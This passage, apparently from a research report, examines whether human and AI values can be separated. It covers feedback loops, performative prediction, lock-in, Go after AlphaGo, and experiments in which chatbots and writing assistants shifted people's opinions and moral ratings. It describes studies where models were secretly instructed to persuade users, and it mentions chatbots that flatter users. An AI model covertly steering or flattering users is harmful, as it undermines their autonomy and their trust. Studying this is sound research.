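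So human and machine values are inseparable in meaning only if the stronger claim about what values are is true, and none of these authors establishes it. Someone could still accept it as a definition, but then we would need another word for the standards that people carry from one situation to another, to ask who holds them.

### Otto's notebook

Another argument for the same conclusion starts from a claim about minds. In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down what he needs to remember. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address in his notebook, while Inga, who has a good memory, recalls it. Clark and Chalmers argued that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, because the entry guides him as Inga's memory guides her. The notebook can play this role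 because he always carries it, can easily consult it and automatically trusts what it contains. They added, with less confidence, that he must also have endorsed the information in the past. They even suggested that a waiter who knows a regular customer's favourite meals might hold one of the customer's desires.

If a waiter can hold a customer's desire, perhaps an AI assistant can hold a user's value. Suppose the woman with the job offer told her assistant years ago that she never wanted work to cost her a relationship, and has since relied on it to sort offers by that standard. In one respect, the assistant is better suited to this than a notebook, because a value has to apply to new cases and the assistant can apply hers to an offer she has not yet read.

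In other respects the assistant fits less well. If she thinks over its answer before accepting it, she is treating the assistant as an adviser. If she automatically accepts a priority she never endorsed, she does not meet Clark and Chalmers's last condition. Schwartz also describes values as tied to feelings, which a stored instruction doesn't provide. It seems more likely that an assistant could hold part of a value, such as a rule for applying it, than a whole value.

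Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that this kind of reasoning confuses causing a mental process with being part of one. A pencil may help a mathematician add, but it does not think that two and two make four, however closely the pencil and the mathematician are connected. Adams and Aizawa also hold that genuine thoughts have meaning in their own right, while the marks in Otto's notebook have meaning only because people give it to them.

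Clark replies that he never relied on the connection alone. His argument depends on the role the entry plays once Otto can rely on it. A single neuron doesn't think that two and two make four either, but neurons are parts of minds. Richard Menary replies that the objection assumes a thinker who is already complete before picking up a tool. On his view, when someone does a long multiplication on paper, writing and reading the figures is part of how she calculates. Adams and Aizawa can still say that the figures are only a cause of her thinking, though an indispensable one, much as oxygen is.

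Clark's reply clears him of a simple fallacy, though it leaves open what makes a process mental. It does not help the argument from practices. Scans, alarms and chatbots may influence people a great deal, but influence is only a causal connection. To show that a person and a machine share a value, one must also show that something in the machine functions as part of that value.

Even then, the values would not have merged. If the assistant stores the woman's standard about relationships, the standard is hers. Its developer may also have trained it to encourage whatever users are leaning towards, but that priority does not become hers just because the same software contains both. The extended mind does have a consequence for separation by intervention, however. An update that deleted her standard would remove one of her values, or part of one, rather than only influence it, just as tearing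 a page out of Otto's notebook would remove one of his beliefs.

### When both sides contribute

Mutual causation is a more serious problem for separating values by origin. Suppose, to simplify, that the extra weight the woman gives to seniority after the conversation equals her existing interest in it multiplied by the emphasis in the model's reply. With an interest of 2 and an emphasis of 3, the weight rises by 6. If either number were zero, it would not rise at all. The whole increase depends on both her interest and the model's emphasis, so we cannot divide the 6 into a share from her and a share from the model.

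Johnson and Verdicchio treat Tay, a Microsoft program that learned from the messages people sent it on Twitter, as an example of co-production. Internet trolls coordinated their messages, Tay began to post racist and antisemitic remarks, and Microsoft shut it down in less than a day. But we can still say what each side contributed, since the trolls supplied the racism and Microsoft supplied a program that would learn it. Johnson and Verdicchio add that Tay gave "racism" a new meaning. People seem instead to have applied a word they already understood to a new kind of case, which would explain why they recognised the problem so quickly.

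Slower changes are harder to trace. In *Understanding value change*, Van de Poel refers only to the birth control pill's "alleged" effect on sexual morality. He also distinguishes describing how values changed from judging whether the change was desirable. People can agree on either question while disagreeing on the other.

Entanglement also makes values harder to separate from data. In the advertising case, a record of who saw the advertisement would look the same whether the program had a rule against showing it to women or it cost more to reach them. The researchers needed to know about the auction to explain why fewer women saw it.

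Two things that have shaped each other can still be changed separately. Verbeek cites Gerard de Vries's work on anaesthesia. Critics at first condemned anaesthesia on moral and theological grounds, but today most people would think it deeply wrong to operate without it. If a hospital ran out of anaesthetics tomorrow, its surgeons would not go back to thinking that patients ought to bear the pain. They would keep their present standard even though the technology helped to produce it.

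## Feedback between people's choices and trained systems

A change in people's values can alter software that learns from them, whereas ether worked the same way after surgeons came to think it wrong to operate without anaesthetics. If a developer keeps retraining a language model on users' ratings, a change in what users care about can alter the next version, which may in turn change what users care about. After a few years, the software may reflect much the same priorities as its users, and it may be hard to tell whether a given priority came from the users or the software.

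### Round the loop

*Human-AI coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2025) defines coevolution as a process in which people and AI algorithms continuously influence each other. The paper focuses mainly on recommender systems. People's choices produce data, developers train a model on the data, the model changes what people see, and people's new choices are used in the next round of training.

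Chatbots could work in the same way. Suppose thousands of people ask one about job offers, and most of them give higher ratings to replies that dwell on salary. The developer trains the next version on those ratings, so it dwells on salary more. Some users then start to think of a job mainly as a salary, and they rate replies accordingly. Each step is an empirical claim, and the loop breaks if any of them is false. Influence runs only from the software to people if the developer never retrains the model, and only from people to the software if they ignore the extra talk of salary.

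A feedback loop can also distort data without changing anyone's values. Pedreschi and colleagues describe a simulation of predictive policing, in which software sends officers each day to the districts with the highest predicted crime. The officers discover crimes where they patrol, and their reports feed the next prediction, so the software keeps sending them back even if no one commits more crimes. In the long run, the simulated distribution of crime became unrealistic compared with historical records.

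### What "evolution" adds to "feedback"

The computer scientist Edward Lee uses "coevolution" in a more literal, Darwinian sense. In *Is Software the Result of Top-Down Intelligent Design or Evolution?*, an essay for Communications of the ACM, he argues that populations of programs reproduce, mutate and die out, evolving alongside human culture. Programmers copy and recombine existing code, and programs that don't benefit people tend not to spread. Lee borrows an example from the French philosopher Alain, who noticed that Breton boatbuilders copied existing boats. A badly made boat sank before anyone could copy it, so in a sense the sea designed the boats. Lee suggests that teenagers may have designed Snapchat in the same sense. In *The Coevolution*, a summary of his 2020 book for the website Rorotoko, he writes that Facebook changes its users and its designers, who then change Facebook.

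Selection can fit software to its users even if no program learns from them. Suppose ten companies release chatbots and never retrain them on user data. One chatbot happens to flatter people and attracts most of the customers, so the other companies copy it. Most of the chatbots now flatter their users, although none learned to do so from user data. Users can therefore influence a machine's values even if the company never trains it on their conversations.

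The analogy is weaker on the human side. Someone whose priorities change has usually learned something. Evolution by natural selection would require people with some priorities to leave more descendants, or at least more imitators, than people with others. Another difference is that programmers have aims, unlike mutations. Lee accepts this but compares programming to breeding animals and says that evolution with human help is still evolution. That seems reasonable, but none of the experiments below tests for selection. Co-evolution in the weaker sense requires only that people and trained systems repeatedly change each other.

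### Two equations

A small model shows why it can be hard to trace influence. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Let h be the weight that a typical user gives to career as against relationships, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let m be the weight that the software's replies give to it. In each round, users move a fraction a of the way towards the software, and retraining moves the software a fraction b of the way towards its users:

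h' = (1 − a)h + a·m

m' = (1 − b)m + b·h

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives m' − h' = (1 − a − b)(m − h). If a is 0.1 and b is 0.3, the gap is multiplied by 0.6 each round. Because b·h + a·m stays constant, h and m both approach (b·h + a·m)/(a + b), calculated from their starting values. With the same a and b, if users start at 0 and the software starts at 1, both approach 0.1/0.4, or 0.25.

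Users who start at 1/3 with software that starts at 0 also end up at 0.25. So do more impressionable users (a = 0.3, b = 0.1) who start at 0 with software that starts at 1/3. The table gives h and then m for each case.

| Round | Career-heavy software | Career-minded users | Impressionable users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 1 | 0.333 and 0 | 0 and 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.100 and 0.700 | 0.300 and 0.100 | 0.100 and 0.300 |
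| 2 | 0.160 and 0.520 | 0.280 and 0.160 | 0.160 and 0.280 |
| 3 | 0.196 and 0.412 | 0.268 and 0.196 | 0.196 and 0.268 |
| 10 | 0.248 and 0.255 | 0.251 and 0.248 | 0.248 and 0.251 |

By round 10 the three cases look almost identical, but the career-minded users care less about their careers than they did at the start, while the users in the other two cases care more. The software changed more than the users did in the case with career-heavy software, and less in the case with impressionable users. Someone who sees only the final agreement cannot tell which of these changes led to it.

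Watching the users from the start would not be enough either. The users' numbers in the first and last columns are the same in every round, because a slight pull towards an extreme machine has the same effect as a strong pull towards a moderate one. Telling these cases apart also requires a record of the software.

In 1993, the economist Charles Manski described a related difficulty that he called the reflection problem. If a teenager behaves much like the average of her friends, they may have influenced her, but she also contributes to that average, and they may all be responding to the same school. Manski compared this to watching a person and their mirror image move together. An observer who knew nothing about mirrors could not tell which was making the other move. With software, the "group average" is roughly what a model learns from its users' data, and the model's output then goes back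 to each of those users.

These equations leave out every other influence on h and m. Each side only moves towards the other, so both always end up between their starting points. The model therefore cannot represent software that exaggerates what it learns.

### Predictions that change what they predict

Computer scientists study a more general version of this loop under the name "performative prediction". *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) begins with the example of a bank that predicts an applicant is likely to default. The bank therefore charges him a high interest rate, which makes him more likely to default.

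Let θ be the settings of a model, and let D(θ) be the data that people produce when the model with those settings is in use. The loss ℓ(Z; θ) measures how badly the model does on a data point Z. A model θ* is performatively stable if

θ* = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(Z; θ) over data from D(θ*)

The model is the best one for the data that its own use produces, so retraining it on those data gives the same model.

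Consider an example, adapted from Perdomo and colleagues, of a feed that predicts who will click on a career article. Half the users have shown interest in careers before (X = 1) and half haven't (X = −1). The chance of a click is 1/2 + 0.2X + 0.2θX, and the model predicts 1/2 + θX. If θ were 0, the model would treat both groups alike, and interested users would click 70 percent of the time. A developer who measured this would set θ to 0.2. The new predictions would raise interested users' click rate to 74 percent, so the next version would have θ = 0.24, the one after that 0.248, and so on towards 0.25. At 0.25, the model correctly predicts that interested users will click 75 percent of the time, but a test of its accuracy would not reveal that the model itself caused five of those percentage points.

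A stable model may not have the lowest possible error. In this example, the developer could reduce the error further by setting θ to 1/3. The model would then predict 83 percent for users who click about 77 percent of the time, but the average squared error would fall from 0.1875 to about 0.183 because the users would have become more predictable. A company that accounted for its own influence could therefore have a reason to push people further apart than simple retraining would.

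Retraining does not always settle down. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

Here ε measures how much the data can shift when the model changes slightly, γ is a minimum for how sharply the loss rises as the model moves away from the best fit, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the model or the data change. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If that number is 0.5, the distance at least halves each time. So retraining converges when people don't respond too strongly to changes in the model and the loss rises sharply enough away from the best fit.

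If any of these assumptions fails, retraining may never settle. In one of their examples, the outcome is always 0 when the model predicts at least 1/2 and always 1 when it predicts less. The retrained model's prediction then alternates between 1 and 0, and no stable model exists. A navigation app that sent every driver down whichever road was emptiest an hour ago might behave like this. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, adds that even when the assumptions hold, retraining reaches the stable model only in the limit of infinitely many rounds, so in practice developers stop once the changes are small.

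This framework assumes that a given model produces the same data whenever the developer deploys it, so people respond to the present model and have no memory of earlier ones. That may be roughly true of clicks, but it is false of lasting changes in values. A woman who learned from last year's chatbot to put her career first may go on doing so after the developer restores the version that preceded it. The two equations do include such a memory, because h carries over from each round to the next. The convergence theorem is therefore little guide to whether people's values will settle down.

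### Software that exaggerates

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested a feedback loop with real people. They showed 50 participants sets of 12 faces for half a second each and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were sadder, but participants answered "more sad" 53 percent of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition program on these 5,000 answers. The program labeled 65 percent of new sets "more sad", although again only half were.

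The program exaggerated the bias because the answers were noisy. When it is hard to tell from the faces what a person will say, a program can improve its guesses by choosing the more common answer more often. The researchers checked this by training the program on random answers, 53 percent of which were "more sad". It then gave that answer every time. When the answers were accurate apart from the same small bias, the program copied the bias without enlarging it.

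Another 50 people then did the task with the program's help. They answered first, saw the program's answer, and could then change their own. Before using the program, they called 49.9 percent of the sets sad, and by the last of six blocks this had risen to 61.4 percent. That figure counts only the answers they gave before seeing the program's answer for the same faces, so they had learned the bias and were not just deferring. When people took the program's place in the chain, the bias did not grow significantly. People who saw the program's answers but thought they came from another person learned less of the bias.

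In a further experiment, participants looked at pictures of financial managers made by the image generator Stable Diffusion. White men appeared in 85 percent of the pictures. Afterwards, the share of trials in which participants picked a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager rose from 32.4 to 38.2 percent. A control group that looked at abstract patterns showed no such rise.

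These results are carefully controlled, but they concern judgements rather than values. There is a correct answer to whether a set of faces is sad, and a participant who says "sad" more often has not started to value sadness. The choice of a financial manager is closer to a social attitude, but it is still a guess about who does what job, and someone who thinks more women should have such jobs could make the same guess. The experiment with faces also completed the loop only once, with new people at each stage. Nobody retrained the program on the last group's answers, and Glickman and Sharot leave open whether the bias lasts. They also found that an accurate program made people more accurate, so such loops do not always exaggerate bias.

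### Lock-in

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) consider what many rounds of feedback might do to a whole population. They call it "lock-in" when one set of ideas, values or beliefs becomes dominant and stays that way while the alternatives fade. A language model trained on everyone's preferences could put all its users in the same echo chamber, whereas recommender systems may put each user in a separate one.

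In one mathematical model, an AI adviser and a group of users all try to estimate the same unknown quantity from their own noisy measurements. The adviser learns from the users' opinions and tells them its overall estimate. Each user treats that estimate as independent evidence, although it is partly based on what that user told the adviser earlier. Users therefore count their own opinions twice, report the result to the adviser with more confidence, and then count them again.

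Whether this does lasting damage depends on trust. Let λ₁ be the weight that the adviser gives to each user's opinion and λ₂ the weight that each user gives to the adviser's, where 1 means taking an opinion entirely at face value. If

(number of users) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

then the group almost surely never reaches the truth, however many measurements people make. In simulations it became confident of a false answer. With 100 users, both weights only need to exceed 0.1. This makes lock-in sound almost inevitable for a chatbot with millions of users, but Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows. The model also holds trust constant, while real people may stop believing an adviser who keeps being wrong. And it concerns beliefs about something that has a true value. Nothing plays that part when a population is deciding how much careers matter,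 unless one thinks that there are facts about what is valuable.

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the process in natural language, using a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano. The model played 100 people with opinions taken from Reddit on four controversial topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations. It also played an authority that summarised their opinions and reported back to them. On every topic, opinions clustered near one end of the scale. These topics do involve values, but a single model played every part, and 100 copies of it may agree more readily than 100 people would.

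For evidence from real people, the researchers used WildChat, a collection of conversations that about 167,000 users had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (both long out of date) over roughly a year. They measured the variety of concepts related to morality, politics or religion in what users wrote. Over the year, variety fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. The researchers then looked at three dates when the website switched to a newer version of a model, reasoning that newer versions had learned from more recent human data. At each date, the trend in variety turned downwards.

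That fits the hypothesis, but the evidence is weak, as Qiu and colleagues acknowledge. When they followed heavy users individually, all six measures pointed towards less variety after an update, but only two results were statistically significant. They do not know why the drops occurred. A new version may be better at certain tasks, so people would use it for those tasks more often. The study also measured which value-laden subjects people brought up, not what they valued. If more users asked for help with the same essay about religious freedom, variety would fall even if nobody's faith had changed.

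### Go after AlphaGo

In the board game Go, one can trace some human behaviour back to a machine. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* notes that AlphaGo estimated the chance of a human playing its famous move 37 at 1 in 10,000. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* uses the same move as its main example of "machine-unique knowledge", meaning knowledge found in a machine but not in people.

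According to *Computers and chess masters*, a study by Choi and colleagues found that the quality of Go players' moves had been fairly stable until a free deep-learning program appeared in early 2017. Move quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and by two points in less than two years, and younger players improved much more than older ones. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* cites work by Shin and colleagues that found a marked increase in new openings between 2018 and 2021. So players did not just converge on a few moves that programs recommended, at least in those years.

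We can tell where the change came from for three reasons. First, AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned by playing against itself with little or no use of human games, so people had almost no influence on the machine. (In the two equations, this means setting b to 0, so the software stays where it is and any convergence is due to the users.) Second, the programs became public at a known time. Third, Go players serving in the Korean army had no access to the new software, and Shin and colleagues found that they did not improve significantly while their peers did.

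Researchers replayed 300 years of human Go games and found that players had increasingly chosen the same moves as a program like AlphaGo Zero. The agreement rose steeply after 2017, but it had been rising long before such a program existed, presumably because people were finding good moves by themselves. Someone who compared human and machine moves without looking at the dates might wrongly credit the machine with the whole increase.

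The software made players more skilled by giving them better ideas about how to win, which was their goal both before and after 2017. Some may also have come to find beauty in moves they once thought ugly, which would be a change of taste, but these studies did not measure that. Game results also helped players decide which of the software's ideas to keep, and values have no comparable measure.

### Records and experiments that could tell them apart

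Suppose each user starts with some interest x in their career, the software always gives career an emphasis of 2x, and users later give it a weight of 5x. The software may have had no effect, and users would have reached 5x anyway. Or they may have stayed at x without the software, and each unit of its emphasis added two units of weight, since x + 2(2x) is also 5x. More data of the same kind cannot distinguish these explanations, because the emphasis never varies among users with the same initial interest.

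Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, prove a general version of this for predictions. If a prediction depends on a person's features in a fixed way, data on features, predictions and outcomes are not in general enough to identify the prediction's effect. The paper also describes ways to identify it. If the software adds some randomness, researchers can compare people who have the same features but got different predictions. If it sorts people with a cut-off, researchers can compare people on either side of it, as Stevenson and Doleac did in Virginia. That comparison is reliable only near the cut-off, unless the effects of the features and of the prediction simply add up. All these methods require a record of the predictions.

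Usually nobody outside the company has such records. Pedreschi and colleagues complain that existing data typically show what users chose but not what the software had recommended or how often the company retrained it. They want researchers to have the recommendations, people's reactions to them, and the retraining that followed for every round. In the two equations, one complete round would be enough to find a and b. The users' movement divided by the gap gives a, which is 0.1/1, or 0.1, for the users of career-heavy software and 0.1/0.333, or 0.3, for the impressionable users. Real records would have to cover many rounds, because people and software also change for other reasons. They would also have to begin before the two sides agree, because once the gap is zero nothing moves and any values of a and b fit the data.

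Timing can still mislead if something else affects both users and the model. A recession might make people worry about money and also fill the next training set with articles about money. If the new model came out just before most users began to worry, the model would look like the cause. A developer can avoid this problem by randomly giving half its users replies with m = 1 and the other half replies with m = 0. After one round, the two groups will differ by a on average, whatever the economy is doing. To measure influence in the other direction, the developer can train copies of the model on data from users with different priorities and compare the results, without releasing the copies.

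Such experiments have ethical limits. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that a lender could not assign interest rates at random, and a company that randomly urged people to leave their partners for a better job would deserve criticism. But a company could vary which of two reasonable considerations comes first, or release a new version in some places a few months before others. Qiu and colleagues suggest that outside researchers could use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies for volunteers.

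Researchers would also need to measure values directly, for example by giving the same people a values questionnaire before and after each new version, because clicks and topics of conversation can change while values stay the same. Measuring values with AI creates another difficulty. In *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026) argue that the same technology now both describes a culture and acts within it. They compare this to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, saying that the more precisely a culture's current state is measured, the worse forecasts of its future become. The comparison is loose, since anyone who knows a and b can predict the results of the two equations perfectly, even with feedback. But if researchers score people's values with a model that its developer keeps retraining on those people's writing, they may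 mistake a change in the model for a change in the people. Using the same old version of the model for all the scoring would reduce that risk.

Even very good records miss what happened before they began. A woman who first talks to a chatbot in 2026 may already have spent fifteen years with feeds that learned from her clicks, so earlier software that nobody kept may have partly shaped the h she begins with.

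## Experiments on whether using AI changes people's values

Assigning people to chatbots at random lets researchers test a chatbot's effect without knowing which feeds people grew up with. People with long exposure to earlier software should end up in every group in similar numbers, so if the groups later differ by more than chance would produce, the chatbot is the likely cause. Several teams have run such experiments, though most measured opinions or moral verdicts rather than values.

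### What an experiment has to measure

An experiment on whether using AI changes people's values has to rule out other explanations for a change in what they say. Suppose the woman with the job offer talks to a language model and then tells a friend that she is leaning towards the job. She may have started to give her career more weight, or she may have learned something about the salary, be in a bolder mood, or be repeating a phrase from the model.

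An experiment on whether using AI changes people's values needs to ask participants about their general standards, not only about the job they used the software for. Their AI-assisted writing is a poor substitute for their answers. According to *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), AI help makes writers seem more extreme in their political opinions and less open to changing their views. A researcher who inferred participants' values from AI-assisted letters might therefore be measuring how the software writes instead of what the participants value.

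The experiment also needs a comparison group, because thinking about a dilemma or filling in a questionnaire can shift people's answers by itself. It needs a delay to separate a passing change from a lasting one. Finally, it needs a new task without the AI, because a woman who gives the same answer about the same job a week later may only be remembering what she said. If her standard has changed, her judgement of other cases should change too.

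### Writing assistants that take sides

An early experiment met few of these conditions but had a large sample. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The rest had an assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. For half of these people, hidden instructions made the assistant argue that social media is good for society, and for the other half, that it is bad. The researchers had to keep repeating the instruction as the text grew, because otherwise the model went along with participants who argued strongly for the opposite view.

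People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that social media is good. Participants with an assistant wrote 63 percent of their sentences entirely themselves, so they were not just accepting text to finish quickly. In a survey later that session, 45 percent of those with the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35 percent of unaided writers. The effect size d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the spread (standard deviation) of individual scores, was 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one. Few people noticed the slant, and even among those whose own view the assistant contradicted, only 30 percent said its suggestions were unbalanced.

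This is good evidence of a change in attitude, but it doesn't establish a change in values. Someone may think better of social media because the assistant reminded her that it keeps families in touch, while valuing family exactly as she did before. The researchers also picked a topic on which they expected few people to have firm views.

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others published a follow-up in 2026 on more divisive questions, such as the death penalty and whether felons should vote. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that over 2,500 people took part in two experiments. Those who saw biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale, even if they accepted none of the suggestions. About three-quarters of the people with an assistant thought it was reasonable and balanced.

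Mor Naaman, who worked on both studies, told Scientific American in *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* that people's attitudes shifted even when his team warned them about the bias, either beforehand or afterwards. Perhaps a warning gives people a reason to distrust the assistant but doesn't supply the arguments it left out. Writing alongside the assistant also seems to matter, because the team found that live suggestions moved attitudes more than the same suggestions shown as fixed text. Jakesch and colleagues had proposed that people partly infer what they think from what they have just written. If people who rejected every suggestion also shifted, that can't be the whole explanation, unless the suggestions influenced what they wrote in their own words.

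Finding out afterwards that an AI influenced a choice may not undo it. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), participants selected a book and later read a debriefing message. The share who kept their book then fell by 1.2 to 5.2 percentage points, depending on the version of the experiment. But people may keep a book because they are curious about it or can't be bothered to change their minds, so this result concerns choices, not values.

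### A thinking partner that recommends nothing

The writing assistants in these attitude studies all argued for a position. Rahman and colleagues tested whether a chatbot can change people's priorities without taking a side. They recruited 200 American adults for three rounds. In each round, participants read a real dilemma from Reddit, wrote advice to the person facing it, and filled in a questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory. One dilemma was the job offer. In another, an 18-year-old wants to be a personal trainer, but his stepfather wants him to study law. In the third, a 23-year-old is about to move out, although his family depends on his rent and his care for a younger sibling. The order of the dilemmas varied between participants.

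Nobody used AI in the first or third round. In the second, 150 people discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini (50 with each) for five messages or ten minutes. The researchers told the models to act as a "thinking partner" and not to advocate values or make recommendations. Every conversation opened with the same question about what was worth considering, so that the model could not simply agree with a participant's first leaning.

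The other 50 people read a fixed text of about 350 words under the same "AI assistant" heading. The researchers had made it by combining answers from the same three models, and it restated considerations already in the dilemma. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of conversation. If merely reading AI-written text also changes people's values, both groups would have changed, and the difference between them would not show it.

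The questionnaire describes people with various priorities, and participants rated from 1 to 6 how much each was like them. Rahman and colleagues divided its 57 items into three sets of 19, so that nobody saw an item twice, and checked on 100 other people that the sets gave similar results. After subtracting each participant's average rating, they took the score for personal focus minus the score for social focus. They then estimated the effect as

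effect = (change among people who conversed) − (change among people who read)

with both changes measured from the first round. Right after the conversation, the effect was 0.43 points for ChatGPT, 0.38 for Claude and 0.31 for Gemini, all towards personal focus. The standard deviation in the first round was about 0.84, so these figures correspond to a d of 0.51, 0.46 and 0.37. If scores followed a bell curve, an effect of this size would move someone from the middle of the original group to somewhere between its 64th and 70th percentile. That is about as large as the effects of experiments that deliberately set out to change people's values.

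Nearly all of the shift came from a rise in self-enhancement, the group of values that includes achievement and power. Participants did not report caring much less about others. Their scores for self-transcendence, which includes concern for others, fell mainly because they had started to rate everything a little higher and the researchers subtracted the average rating.

By the third round, the effect was between −0.06 and 0.08, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. People returning to their earlier priorities explains only part of this change. The scores of those who had conversed fell by 0.20 to 0.27 points, while the scores of those who had read rose by 0.11. About a third of the gap closed because the comparison group caught up, and it is unclear why it did. The conversations may still have had a lasting effect, because in the third round people who had conversed differed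 less from one another in how pronounced their priorities were than one would expect from the comparison group. They had not, however, moved towards the same ranking.

Conversation also took a median of 3.7 minutes longer than reading, so extra time to think might explain some of the effect. A comparison group that spent the same time making notes or talking to another person would help to settle this.

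Rahman and colleagues suspect that the direction of the shift reflects the models' slant. Other researchers have found that commercial models tend to express the values of Western, educated and rich societies, which give personal interests more weight, and three companies' models all had the same effect. However, the same three models supplied the fixed text, and reading it did not produce a shift of that size or in that direction. The slant could still have appeared in the models' live replies, since their emphasis wasn't fixed in advance. Alternatively, typing out one's own views for ten minutes may turn anyone's attention to personal goals, whatever the model writes back. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

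The experiment also cannot show that the shift changed anyone's advice, because the researchers did not score which side the advice favoured. They did find that participants reused words and ideas from their own conversation more than from someone else's conversation with the same model about the same dilemma. Participants were also judging strangers' problems, and someone deciding about their own partner might be easier or harder to influence.

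### A chatbot that argues about right and wrong

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tried to shift people's moral values in a chosen direction and tested them again after two weeks. The 53 participants were recruited at the University of Hong Kong and were mostly in their twenties. They rated how immoral eight acts were, and how much punishment each deserved, on scales from 1 to 9. The acts included a manager promoting a relative who performs badly and a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler.

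After each rating, a participant talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. For four of the acts, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to change the rating without revealing its aim. For the other four, it chatted about neutral subjects such as cats and dogs. When trying to persuade, the chatbot brought up mitigating factors, such as pressure on the person who did the act, if the first rating was above 5, and harms and duties if it was below 5. If the rating was 5, the chatbot chose between these approaches at random. Forty-seven participants rated the same acts again 14 to 16 days later.

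| Average immorality rating | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Neutral chat (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Both kinds of persuasion seem to have worked, and neither effect had faded after two weeks. The row for strictness includes only 26 of the people who returned, because the others had rated none of the relevant acts below 5.

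The researchers had the chatbot always argue towards the middle of the scale, which is a serious problem because ratings tend to move that way even without persuasion. A rating is partly accidental, so someone who rates an act 8 today might usually rate it 7. People who first give high ratings will therefore tend to give lower ones later, and people who first give low ratings will tend to give higher ones. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

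The row for neutral chat doesn't remove the problem, because it mixes high and low ratings, whose movements partly cancel out. Teng and colleagues' overall "persuasion index" has the same problem. For discussed acts, they divided the movement in the chatbot's intended direction by the first rating. For the others, they divided the signed change by the first rating. If regression alone moves one act from 8 to 7 and another from 2 to 3, the index is the average of 1/8 and 1/2, or about 0.31, when the chatbot discussed both acts. When it discussed neither, the index is the average of −1/8 and 1/2, or about 0.19, so the chatbot would appear persuasive although it had persuaded nobody. The published averages after two weeks were 0.158 for discussed acts and 0.030 for the rest.

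Teng and colleagues checked for regression to the mean in their supplementary material by comparing discussed acts with undiscussed acts whose ratings had started on the same side of 5. Over the first five minutes, ratings changed significantly for the discussed acts but not for the matched undiscussed ones. The immediate effect therefore remains after this check, although for leniency it is only just significant (p = 0.045).

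The check is much less reassuring about the following two weeks. Undiscussed acts that had started above 5 fell significantly during that time, which the researchers themselves attribute to regression, while acts that the chatbot had discussed stayed about where they were. They conclude that persuasion lasted. But consider this case, in which the first row rounds their averages for leniency and the second is invented:

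| | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussed | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Not discussed, also started high | 7.5 | 7.5 | 6.8 |

These numbers fit all the results of the check, in which ratings of the discussed acts fell first, ratings of the undiscussed acts fell later, and the chatbot had made no difference after two weeks. Ruling out regression to the mean would require comparing the change from the first rating to the last in both groups, which the supplement doesn't report. The evidence for a lasting effect is somewhat better for strictness, because the average rose by about 1.5 points and regression would have to be large to explain all of that. But few people contributed to that result, and the matched comparison over the two weeks was not statistically significant.

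Thinking about any act for five minutes may also make people's verdicts more moderate, because they notice complications. Participants who chatted about cats had no such opportunity, and regression checks can't exclude this explanation. The researchers could have solved both problems by choosing at random the direction in which the chatbot pushed each rating. It would then have pushed some ratings of 7.5 up and others down, and neither regression nor moderation could have produced the difference between them.

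The punishment ratings also fit poorly with the claim that people's moral values changed. When the chatbot argued for leniency, participants did not significantly reduce the punishment they recommended, either immediately or later. When it argued for strictness, they recommended more, but the increase was significant only after two weeks. Teng and colleagues reply that the chatbot's instructions concerned immorality and that punishment is a separate kind of judgement. This is reasonable, since someone can think an act less wrong and still want a rule enforced. But if a person had come to care less about favouritism, one would expect some effect on how she wants to treat the manager. Regression to the mean would explain the pattern fairly easily. The researchers sorted acts by their immorality ratings, so punishment ratings should regress less.

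Participants judged particular acts, so even a real change in their ratings might not be a change in values as this report uses the word. Someone who becomes more lenient towards the manager may care less about fairness, or may now suspect that the relative was treated badly in her old job. Asking about a new case of favouritism that no chatbot had discussed would have helped to distinguish these explanations. Finally, participants found the persuasive and neutral chatbots equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues take this to mean that people were unaware of the influence, but people can notice that a chatbot is trying to persuade them and still find it no more convincing than a neutral one.

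### Why one effect faded and the other seemed to last

The experiments differ in so many ways that any explanation of their results is conjecture.

| Experiment | What people rated | Compared with | Last measurement | New case without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
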